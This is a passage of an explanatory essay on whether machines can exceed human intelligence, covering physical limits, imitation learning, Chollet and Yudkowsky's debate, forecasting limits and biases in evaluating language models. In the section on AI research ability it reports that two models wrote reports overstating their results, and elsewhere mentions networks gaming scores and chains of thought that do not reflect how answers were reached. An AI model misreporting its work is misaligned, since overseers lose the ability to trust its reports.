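Freitas took the maximum SQ from the physicist Hans Bremermann, whose derivation other physicists have criticised for misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's better-founded calculation gives almost the same maximum, 50.7. The human figure is less secure because it depends on which mass is used. In the book *Xenology*, Freitas estimates that a 70-kilogram man processes at least 10¹² bits a second. Dividing that by the mass of the whole body gives an SQ of about 10, which is three points, or a factor of 1,000, lower than the figure for a single neuron.

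SQ measures only how densely a thing processes information, so the 37-point gap between people and the maximum is not a gap in intelligence. Freitas acknowledged that a badly programmed brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid, and he gives honeybees and people roughly the same score because their neurons are alike. A thousand brains also score the same as one, because the formula divides by mass. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and weighs a kilogram or so, which gives it an SQ of about 16 whether it is running the best AI model in the world or doing useless arithmetic.

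Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, distinguishes physical limits from other limits, such as how complex a problem is, how well anyone can write the software and how much information a mind can collect. Faster hardware sometimes helps little with these. If each extra piece of a puzzle doubles the number of arrangements to check, a machine that checks 10¹⁵ arrangements a second can solve a 66-piece puzzle in a day. Lloyd's computer, at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ a second, would be more than 10³⁵ times as fast. In a day it could solve a 184-piece puzzle, which is less than three times as large.

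A better method could do far more. If a method could solve a puzzle of n pieces in n² steps, the slower machine could handle 9 billion pieces in a day. For many problems of this kind, nobody knows whether such a method exists.

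## Arguments that human performance is a ceiling

The laws of physics allow machines to think much better than humans, so a ceiling at the human level would need another cause. Sceptics have suggested the text that AI models learn from, the nature of reasoning, human culture, and limits on how much of the world anyone can predict.

No such ceiling can apply to every task, because machines are already far above us in some games. Rating lists for chess programs put Stockfish at around 3,650, while Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. Under the Elo system, a player who is d points weaker than an opponent can expect an average score per game of

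1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

For a gap of 768 points, the expected score is about 0.012 per game, so Carlsen could expect to draw two or three games out of 100 and lose the rest. This figure is rough because the lists rate programs by their games against other programs, but the lead is plainly very large. In Go, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016 lost all 100 games against its successor, AlphaGo Zero, the following year.

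Anyone who believes in a ceiling therefore has to explain why other kinds of thinking are not like chess and Go.

### Can a model outdo the people it learns from?

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would presumably write as people do, mistakes included. On this view, a model that wrote better than its sources would be imitating them inaccurately.

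Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose several experts supply equal shares of the training data, and a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as the experts do collectively. The model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's score, even with unlimited data.

The proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random in the proportions it has learned. Users can make a model favour its likelier answers by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ. The model then raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if every player finds the best move in a chess position 40% of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10% of the time, an exact imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the weights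 become 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for the best move and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 for each mistake, so the model finds the best move about 98% of the time. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, which can be right more often than any of the voters.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the written moves and results, not the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, another from players up to 1,300, and a third from players up to 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability, the first two reached ratings of about 1,500, but the third did not surpass its players.

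Most of the improvement came from a few positions, probably ones where a weak player would blunder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a player rated 1,500 who makes scattered mistakes, and that a vote removes those mistakes. Stronger players chose more similar moves, so a vote among them had less to correct. Zhang and colleagues add that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

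*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can outdo its sources besides removing their scattered mistakes. One is skill selection, where the model draws on different experts for different questions, and the other is skill generalization, where it goes beyond what any of them knew. A model that combined the best of every expert would already be better than any one person across many fields.

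Yudkowsky (2023) objects in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the product has to factor it, which can be far beyond any person. Similarly, a scientist writes down how an experiment turned out, while a model that predicts the results section has to work out how it would turn out. Training therefore keeps rewarding a model for better prediction after it has surpassed the people who wrote the text.

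Yudkowsky also wrote that the model's task is "harder than being an actual human". In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one reader objected that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel between brains and models. Yudkowsky replied to the reader that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text.

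A better objection in the comments was that nobody had shown that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, could become such good predictors. This is correct, because training can reward an ability that a model never acquires. For example, no model can factor large numbers just because it has read many web pages. Another reader cited an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model's own mistakes lead it astray. For example, a model that wrongly writes that a chess queen has been captured will continue as though the queen were gone. Others replied that people also make such mistakes, but then notice and fix them.

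Developers have since got around the problem by also training models on results that a computer can check. The model tries many answers, a program marks them, and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. Human text then no longer sets the standard. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It played against itself, and only winning counted. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo Zero took three days to get far beyond what people had learned about Go over many generations.

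In mathematics, a proof checker can do what the rules do in Go. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof's 17 million lines of code are probably more than people have ever written in Lean.

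The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the steps.

In the same year, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, according to Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith. In September OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. No human expert had found these solutions, and the models that produced them were first trained to predict human text. The argument from imitation may still hold for a model trained only to imitate people, at tasks where people all make similar mistakes, but the best models are no longer trained only by imitation.

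### Are people universal reasoners?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that machines may become faster than people but will never have thoughts that people can't have. He explained why in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Any general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch counts the brain as one, which would make speed and memory our only hardware limits. We can extend both with the same technology that a machine would use.

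The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the limit is anything else, he says, Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

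Something could have an explanation that other minds can grasp and human minds can't, without being supernatural. Deutsch's answer therefore also needs the premise that human minds can reach every explanation. One reader of the forum post pointed out that if this premise were false, we couldn't easily discover it, because we would be unable to think of the explanations we were missing.

More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and struggle with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that so large a group can't have faulty hardware, so the difference must be in their software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. Patel replied that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which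 is odd if upbringing and choice explain the differences between people. Deutsch suggested that adults might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share, such as an aspect of their appearance, but he had no evidence for this.

Whoever is right about the cause, Deutsch's argument sets little limit on how well machines could perform. He thinks nearly everyone has the same range, yet some people invent quantum computing and others can't add up a deposit slip. Machines with the same range as people could still outperform us by at least as wide a margin.

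Speed and memory also matter more than "only" implies. Another reader of the forum post imagined explaining semiconductor physics to his kindergarten-age self. The child could carry out every logical step but would not understand what any of it was for. Einstein said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, and the pencil helped because what he wrote down was simple enough to take back into his head.

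*The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that output nobody could ever follow would not count as superior intelligence. On this view, a mathematician whose proof no other mathematician can understand has failed to communicate a proof.

The Riemann proof is close to such a case. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof only as code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading 250,000 pages at 20 a day would take one person 34 years. Torres quotes Quanta Magazine's expectation that mathematicians will probably accept the proof before anyone understands it. They can do so because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a result, even if the proof has not yet explained to anyone why the result is true.

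Mathematicians may well extract the main ideas within a few years, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects. That would fit Deutsch's claim that people can eventually understand anything. But they may understand it only long after a machine has moved on to something else, so even if Deutsch is right, human performance is not a ceiling.

### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the whole idea of "smarter than humans". He complains that Bostrom, by drawing a line from animals to geniuses, treats intelligence like loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine extending the line. Kelly thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single direction in which to extend it. In the version on his site, The Technium, he adds that these dimensions are not infinite, that cost will limit the imitation of human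 thought in other materials, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds this argument unconvincing and expects superhuman AI eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes. Kelly is right that no single scale covers everything, but a machine that was ahead in every dimension would rank first however the dimensions were weighted.

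Being better than people at everything is a very demanding condition. If a machine has a 90% chance of being better than people at each of ten unrelated abilities, the chance that it is better at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred abilities, the chance is about 0.003%. So people may keep finding things they do better than machines long after machines are better at nearly everything.

A machine can also have weaknesses in the subject it is best at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had beaten a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while drawing its play to other parts of the board. Another computer program had found this tactic, which a human opponent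 would have spotted. The Go program could still beat any professional who played normally.

Kelly's claim that the dimensions of intelligence are finite doesn't help locate a ceiling. Yudkowsky calls the step from "it has a limit" to "the limit is nothing to worry about" the "harmless supernova fallacy". A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit won't protect you from it. If arithmetic speed has a maximum, ENIAC showed that it is far above human speed. Kelly argues well against a single ranking of minds and against the expectation that a machine will pass us at everything at the same time, but he gives no argument that people are near the top of any particular dimension.

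### Does intelligence belong to the culture?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence can't explode because so little of it is in the brain. Children who grow up without human company never properly learn to speak. Someone with great natural ability 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few problems to work on. And people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, which suggests to Chollet that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do.

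He therefore credits science to civilisation, by which he means billions of brains together with the books, computers and institutions they have built over thousands of years. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his observation that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. On this argument, civilisation may one day build a machine smarter than a person, but that machine could no more design a better one alone than a person could.

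Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet's essay repeatedly asks why its arguments don't also apply to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are also part of a larger system and depend on their surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzee isn't much more powerful than the others, but this didn't stop humans from walking on the Moon. He argues that the differences between people can't show what is possible either, because human brains are so alike, even those of a village idiot and Einstein.

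Yudkowsky also points to Go, which has the kind of culture Chollet describes. Players learn from masters, who learned from earlier masters and from a vast store of recorded games. No person could work out Go strategy alone and then beat the best professionals, but AlphaGo Zero did so through self-play. Yudkowsky asks why the same could never happen with scientific reasoning. A sceptic can answer that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a scientist has to discover the rules by experiment, so three days of self-play would teach a machine little about biology.

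The two also disagree about scientific progress. Chollet says that science advances at a steady pace although it keeps getting more people and better tools. In his view, physics progressed about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but he attributes the lack of acceleration to bureaucracy and the need to educate each new person from scratch. He expects that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, their field might advance 50 times as fast, even if experiments outside their computers ran no faster. That number is a guess, but it would be surprising if nothing changed.

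Chollet's view has some support from other academics. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Boaz Barak partly agrees with him. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue that comparing AI with an individual misses something essential about human intelligence.

The record in mathematics fits parts of both accounts. Claude drew on human work. Alpöge worked with it for months, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres. The code also builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics built by a large community. But most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt each, and mathematicians drawing on their shared knowledge without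 AI had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

Machines also take over work that the culture used to do slowly. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates how long people would have needed to translate OpenAI's 166 pages into Lean. A page of an undergraduate textbook takes about 40 hours, and a page of research perhaps 20 times as much effort, which gives

166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours,

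or some 66 years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours on the clock may include many machines working side by side, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, a community that relied on people to do this would have waited years.

Culture does limit machines when nobody has written it down. Smith's example is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Smith says nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks that different employees use, sometimes without noticing, and a model can't read about them. Smith expects companies will eventually record such work with cameras and sensors for AI to learn from. Until then, an AI that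 is brilliant at physics may still be worse at making mirrors than the people at Zeiss.

### Chance and chaos

In a passage that Smith quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many of the tasks people worry about most have a limit that no amount of intelligence can move. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. Other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

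A common way of scoring forecasts shows how little room there can be. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so a lower score is better. If an event has a probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error. For a candidate with a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average, while one who said 60% would score 0.22. Telling them apart would take a great many elections.

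Chollet has more recently made a general claim of this kind in posts that Smith quotes. He describes intelligence as a rate of conversion with a best possible value. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, and at some point the ball is round enough that more work hardly matters. He thinks smart people are not quite at that point individually. He expects machines to be faster and have better memories, but says people can get much of that from computers.

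One of Yudkowsky's examples, from his earlier reply to Chollet, shows when this is true. Take a coin that comes up heads 73% of the time. A simple rule due to Laplace estimates the chance of heads as

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

After a couple of hundred flips, the estimate will be close to 73%, and a superintelligence that had only the record of flips could hardly do better. But if the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip. Someone who knew only Laplace's rule would have called the rule's remaining error irreducible.

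So an error is only irreducible for a given set of information and a given ability to find patterns in it. An election may look like a coin toss to today's best forecasters because the outcome is random, or because they are missing something. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has machines quickly surpassing people, rejected Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in a 2025 reply. In principle, researchers can settle the matter by continuing to compare the forecasts of people and machines, though the formula above implies that this will be slow.

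Smith thinks much of the world may follow "cloud laws", his term for regular patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Language is his main example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws that would let a computer talk like a person, and language models then learned to do it without anyone being able to write down how.

Small errors grow in chaotic systems, so the returns on better information diminish very quickly, however clever the forecaster. For example, if the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements that are a thousand times as accurate allow for about ten more doublings, which extends useful forecasts by only about 20 days.

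In the 2026 hurricane season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30% at five days, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. It did about as well as the centre on the strength of storms. Agence France-Presse reported in November that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. If people were near the limit of what can be predicted in any field, one might expect it to be this one, because weather is the standard example of chaos and forecasters have worked on hurricanes for decades with satellites, aircraft and supercomputers.

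The official forecasters already had help from AI models, which the centre has used since June 2025, and they rank DeepMind's among their best tools. Trained people with good software, the combination that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to remain competitive, still did worse on five-day paths than the software alone. The gain of one extra day is modest, as one would expect when chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, but people had not reached that limit.

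Success in forecasting hurricanes does not settle whether machines can forecast elections much better than people. Weather services have recorded the atmosphere every few hours for decades, and the same physics applies to every storm, whereas a country holds a national election every few years and its politics change in between. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about elections. But a machine that was only slightly better at each forecast could still profit, since a slight advantage adds up over thousands of bets. Similarly, a machine only as persuasive as a skilled campaigner could hold millions of conversations at once.

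Some questions can only be answered by experiment. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that different causes can produce exactly the same observations. If people who sleep badly are also anxious, the figures may fit equally well whether the anxiety causes the bad sleep or the bad sleep causes the anxiety. To find out, somebody has to change one and see what happens to the other. This limits a machine that can only read, but it limits people in the same way, so it gives them no lasting advantage over a machine with access to a laboratory.

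### Searches that grow too fast

On puzzles where each extra piece doubles the number of arrangements to check, even Lloyd's computer could not get much further than a far slower one. The number of routes in the travelling salesman problem grows even faster, with (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips for n cities. For 30 cities, a machine that checked 10¹⁵ trips a second would need about 140 million years to find the shortest. Deutsch mentions this problem as one where speed does limit us, since some cases would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

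Nobody solves the travelling salesman problem by trying every route. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. Theorists suspect that some cases will defeat any method, but their results mostly concern worst cases and exact answers. A delivery company is usually happy with a route that is 1% too long.

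The "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet cited in 2017, sets an even broader limit. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than random guessing. Yudkowsky replies that almost all of those problems are pure noise. In a world like that, a coin that had come up heads a million times would be as likely as ever to come up tails. Our world has patterns, and a mind that can find more kinds of pattern will solve more of the problems in it. If the theorem showed that machines can't reason better than people, it would also show that people can't reason better than mice.

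In a result from November 2026, an AI reached a limit set by the problem it was solving. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect a number of towns, given the cost of every possible link. With 20 towns, all of which can be linked directly, there are 20¹⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ ways to connect them without a redundant link. People had known fast methods for a century, but they lacked one that used no random choices and whose running time was guaranteed to grow only in proportion to the number of links. No method can do fundamentally better, because it has to look at every link at least once.

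Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November. According to Aaronson's blog, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The practical gain is small, since earlier methods were very nearly as fast. But researchers had looked for a method this fast for decades, so human performance was below the true ceiling even on a problem where the ceiling was known and close.

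In some problems, the number of possibilities grows too fast for any reasoner to search them all. This will keep even a superintelligence from playing perfect chess or breaking a well-made code by trying every key. But it is no reason to expect machines to stop at human level, because the limit isn't specific to humans. When no one can find the exact answer, the best approximation wins, and Stockfish beats Carlsen because it approximates perfect play better than he does.

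### Where people are still ahead

Machines remain well behind people at some important kinds of work. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models can do AI research. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were.

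This is the best recent evidence for Chollet's claim that machines won't easily design better machines. But it covers only one method and two models, and models from that year also proved theorems that no one had been able to prove. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but still did not fully match the human result. The method was not new to these models, so a lack of ideas can't have been their only difficulty.

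Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its abilities. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful fits the gap they describe.

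The pattern makes sense if models now get much of their ability from checked results. Lean can check a step of a proof in a fraction of a second, so a model can practise on millions of steps. Checking an idea for a training method requires training a model with it, which takes time and money, and the result may not hold for larger models. An essay or a research plan may have no check except a person's opinion. The worry about imitation then applies again, because a model that learns to please human judges learns only what those judges can recognise as good.

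## Whether tests built around people misjudge machines

Most tests of AI consist of tasks chosen because people find them difficult or useful. Critics call such tests anthropocentric, meaning that they take human abilities, interests or conditions as the standard for everything else. Some critics think the tests make machines look worse than they are, by missing what machines do well or by penalizing them for failing in unfamiliar ways. Others think the tests make machines look better than they are, because a good exam result predicts less about what else a machine can do than it would for a person.

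Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that researchers increasingly describe language models in human terms. They identify five assumptions behind this language, including that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks meant for humans.

### What the tests leave out

Language models learn to predict every word of a text, while exams test only the parts that people care about. Take the sentence "She missed the train and wrote to her brother in Lima, the capital of Peru." A quiz would blank out "Peru", because that fact is worth knowing. Training also scores the model's guesses at "missed", "wrote" and "brother" in the same way. Schools don't teach people to guess such words, and language models became better than people at it years ago.

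Since GPT-4 came out, some people have argued that exams must badly understate its intelligence, and that it may already have been past the human level. People study hard for exam questions, while predicting text gives those questions no special importance, yet GPT-4 rivalled people on many of them. It is as if a novelist who cared only about writing better stories turned out to know as much physics as the physicists.

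The argument establishes that models have skills no exam covers. But concluding that a model is more intelligent than people overall requires deciding how much weight to give guessing "brother" relative to everything else, and there is no neutral way to set those weights. It is reasonable for exams to test knowledge of capitals, since hardly anyone needs a machine that guesses filler words. The premise that mathematics and programming are sidelines for models has also become less true, because developers now train models on problems with checkable answers.

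### Failures with an incidental cause

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, what they could do under ideal conditions. A student may know the material but fail an exam because of nerves, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that AI researchers apply this distinction almost entirely to models' successes. In their view, researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded without the competence being tested, but take a failure to show that the model lacks it.

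Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something incidental may have caused it. In one of their examples, a researcher shows a model two sentences, "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and asks which is better English. The researcher could instead check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, and models often do better on this second test. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it. A four-year-old, for example, can follow many grammatical rules without being able to answer questions about them.

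Unequal test conditions can also lead researchers to underestimate machines. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making a verb agree with a distant noun in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any people had been tested on.

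Some models fail because they have too little time to compute. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can make more or fewer passes over a problem before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes the model preferred "jars", but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few passes would have concluded that the model couldn't work this out.

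It is harder to tell whether an extra demand is incidental when it is close to the skill under test. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model matched or beat the average person at puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell later found that models did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and that models count badly without a tool such as a program they can run.

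If any failure can be blamed on something incidental, no failure can count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model to find which parts cause the failure. If they differ from the parts that produce its successes, the cause is incidental. This is sensible but difficult, and researchers can't do it with a commercial model whose workings are secret. An easier check is to supply the missing help and test again. If a model solves scrambled puzzles once a program does the counting, its trouble was with counting, although it still fails for anyone who needs the puzzles solved without the program.

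### Correct answers by other methods

The other error that Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", concerns successes. It is the assumption that a model can't really be competent at something if it does it differently from people. They argue that a model can add if its method works for any two numbers, even if no person has ever added that way. A model that had only memorised a table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

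Testers can often tell these two cases apart without knowing the method. A table of every sum of two eight-digit numbers would need about four quadrillion entries, more than any model could store. A model that gets nearly all such sums right must therefore have some general way of adding.

A dispute over "reasoning" models shows why method still matters. Before they answer, these models write out a chain of thought that reads like a person working through a problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several findings that cast doubt on whether the models work that way. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Another team found that rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. A third found that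 30% to 60% of the steps in some models had hardly any effect on the answer.

Kambhampati suspects that the models are doing something between looking up patterns and reasoning, and that the text mainly triggers recall. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the critical research as based on obsolete models, and thinks discussing what models can do is more productive. He can point to a general-purpose OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, in May 2026.

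The findings about dots and wrong steps show that a model's written reasoning may not describe how it got its answer, but they don't show that its actual method is bad. Concluding that the method isn't real reasoning because it differs from ours is the error Millière and Rathkopf describe. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has a better objection. Her research found models solving visual puzzles by superficial shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on one set of puzzles may fail on the next. This matters little in mathematics, because a proof that passes a checker is valid however the model found it. Where no such check exists, knowing the method is one of the few ways to guess whether the next answer will be right.

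### Machines against an ideal person

Critics also tend to judge machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging nonhumans this way "anthropofabulation". In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he finds this bias in four standard complaints about neural networks: they need too much data, tiny changes to a picture can fool them, nobody can tell how they reach their decisions, and they find ways to score points without solving the problem.

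One complaint about machines is that they need far more data than people do. ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train programs to recognise objects, has 14 million labelled pictures, while a person can supposedly learn a new written character from a single example. Buckner replies that human learning involves far more examples than common sense supposes. If a child takes in one new view a second for 12 hours a day, the child sees nearly 16 million views a year, more than ImageNet contains. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody labels most of those views, but a person who learns a character from one example has been looking at shapes for years.

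Buckner answers the other complaints similarly. People can't fully explain their own decisions either, and they often chase a reward instead of doing the job, as pupils do when they cram for a test. Buckner also thinks networks may sometimes be right about the pictures that are thought to fool them.

But a fault can still be harmful when people share it. A driverless car that misreads a road sign with a sticker on it is dangerous even though people have optical illusions. Buckner's reply about data is also weaker in some cases than in others. AlphaGo played about 2,000 times as many games of Go as Lee Sedol, and a childhood spent looking at things would hardly make up the difference. Buckner's point is best taken as advice to test actual people under the same conditions as the machine. Romero and colleagues found that, even then, testers often choose those people badly.

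### When an exam flatters a machine

Exams work well for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who has passed a law exam can almost certainly count to 60 and follow a tangled string with a finger. Examiners don't check such basic skills in people, but they would have to check them in a language model.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%. Three people are a tiny sample, but the lowest scored 94.1%, and sampling error could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

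Tests designed for people tend to show what models have in common with us and to miss weaknesses that we don't share. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed looking for those weaknesses by considering what models are trained to do, which is mostly to predict the next word of text from the internet (autoregression). They reasoned that if this training shapes everything a model does, the model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with the answer.

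One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Only one decoding is correct, and a person who knows the rule can apply it whether or not the message makes sense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when the answer was a jumble of words.

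McCoy and colleagues derived the prediction from Bayes' rule, which says how to combine evidence with prior expectations. The probability that a model should give to an output, given an input, is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the coded message fits a possible decoding, and the second is how likely that decoding is as a piece of text. In a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for all others, so the second would make no difference. But neural networks rarely give such certain values. Suppose a model puts the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and of "changed" at 0.1, and "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model gives "changed" a probability of about 85% even though the coded message fits "chanted" better.

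When the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On sentences like this one, with a single unlikely word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

How common a task is on the internet also affected GPT-4's accuracy. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it appears online more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12, which is no harder. GPT-4 got at least half of its messages right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones, and fewer than 3% right for every other shift. An examiner who tried only a shift of 13 would have thought that GPT-4 knew how shift ciphers work, which would have been a safe conclusion about a person.

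McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks. Accuracy depended on the likelihood of the answer in nearly all the comparisons that tested this, but the likelihood of the input made little or no difference on most tasks. They claim that some examples are harder for models than others for reasons that would not occur to someone who tests people, but not that models can't do the tasks. They mostly asked for an immediate answer, and they acknowledge that models do much better when they work through a problem in steps.

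#### Later models

McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and found that it had mostly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters. A gap reappeared when they made the tasks harder. Accuracy also still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

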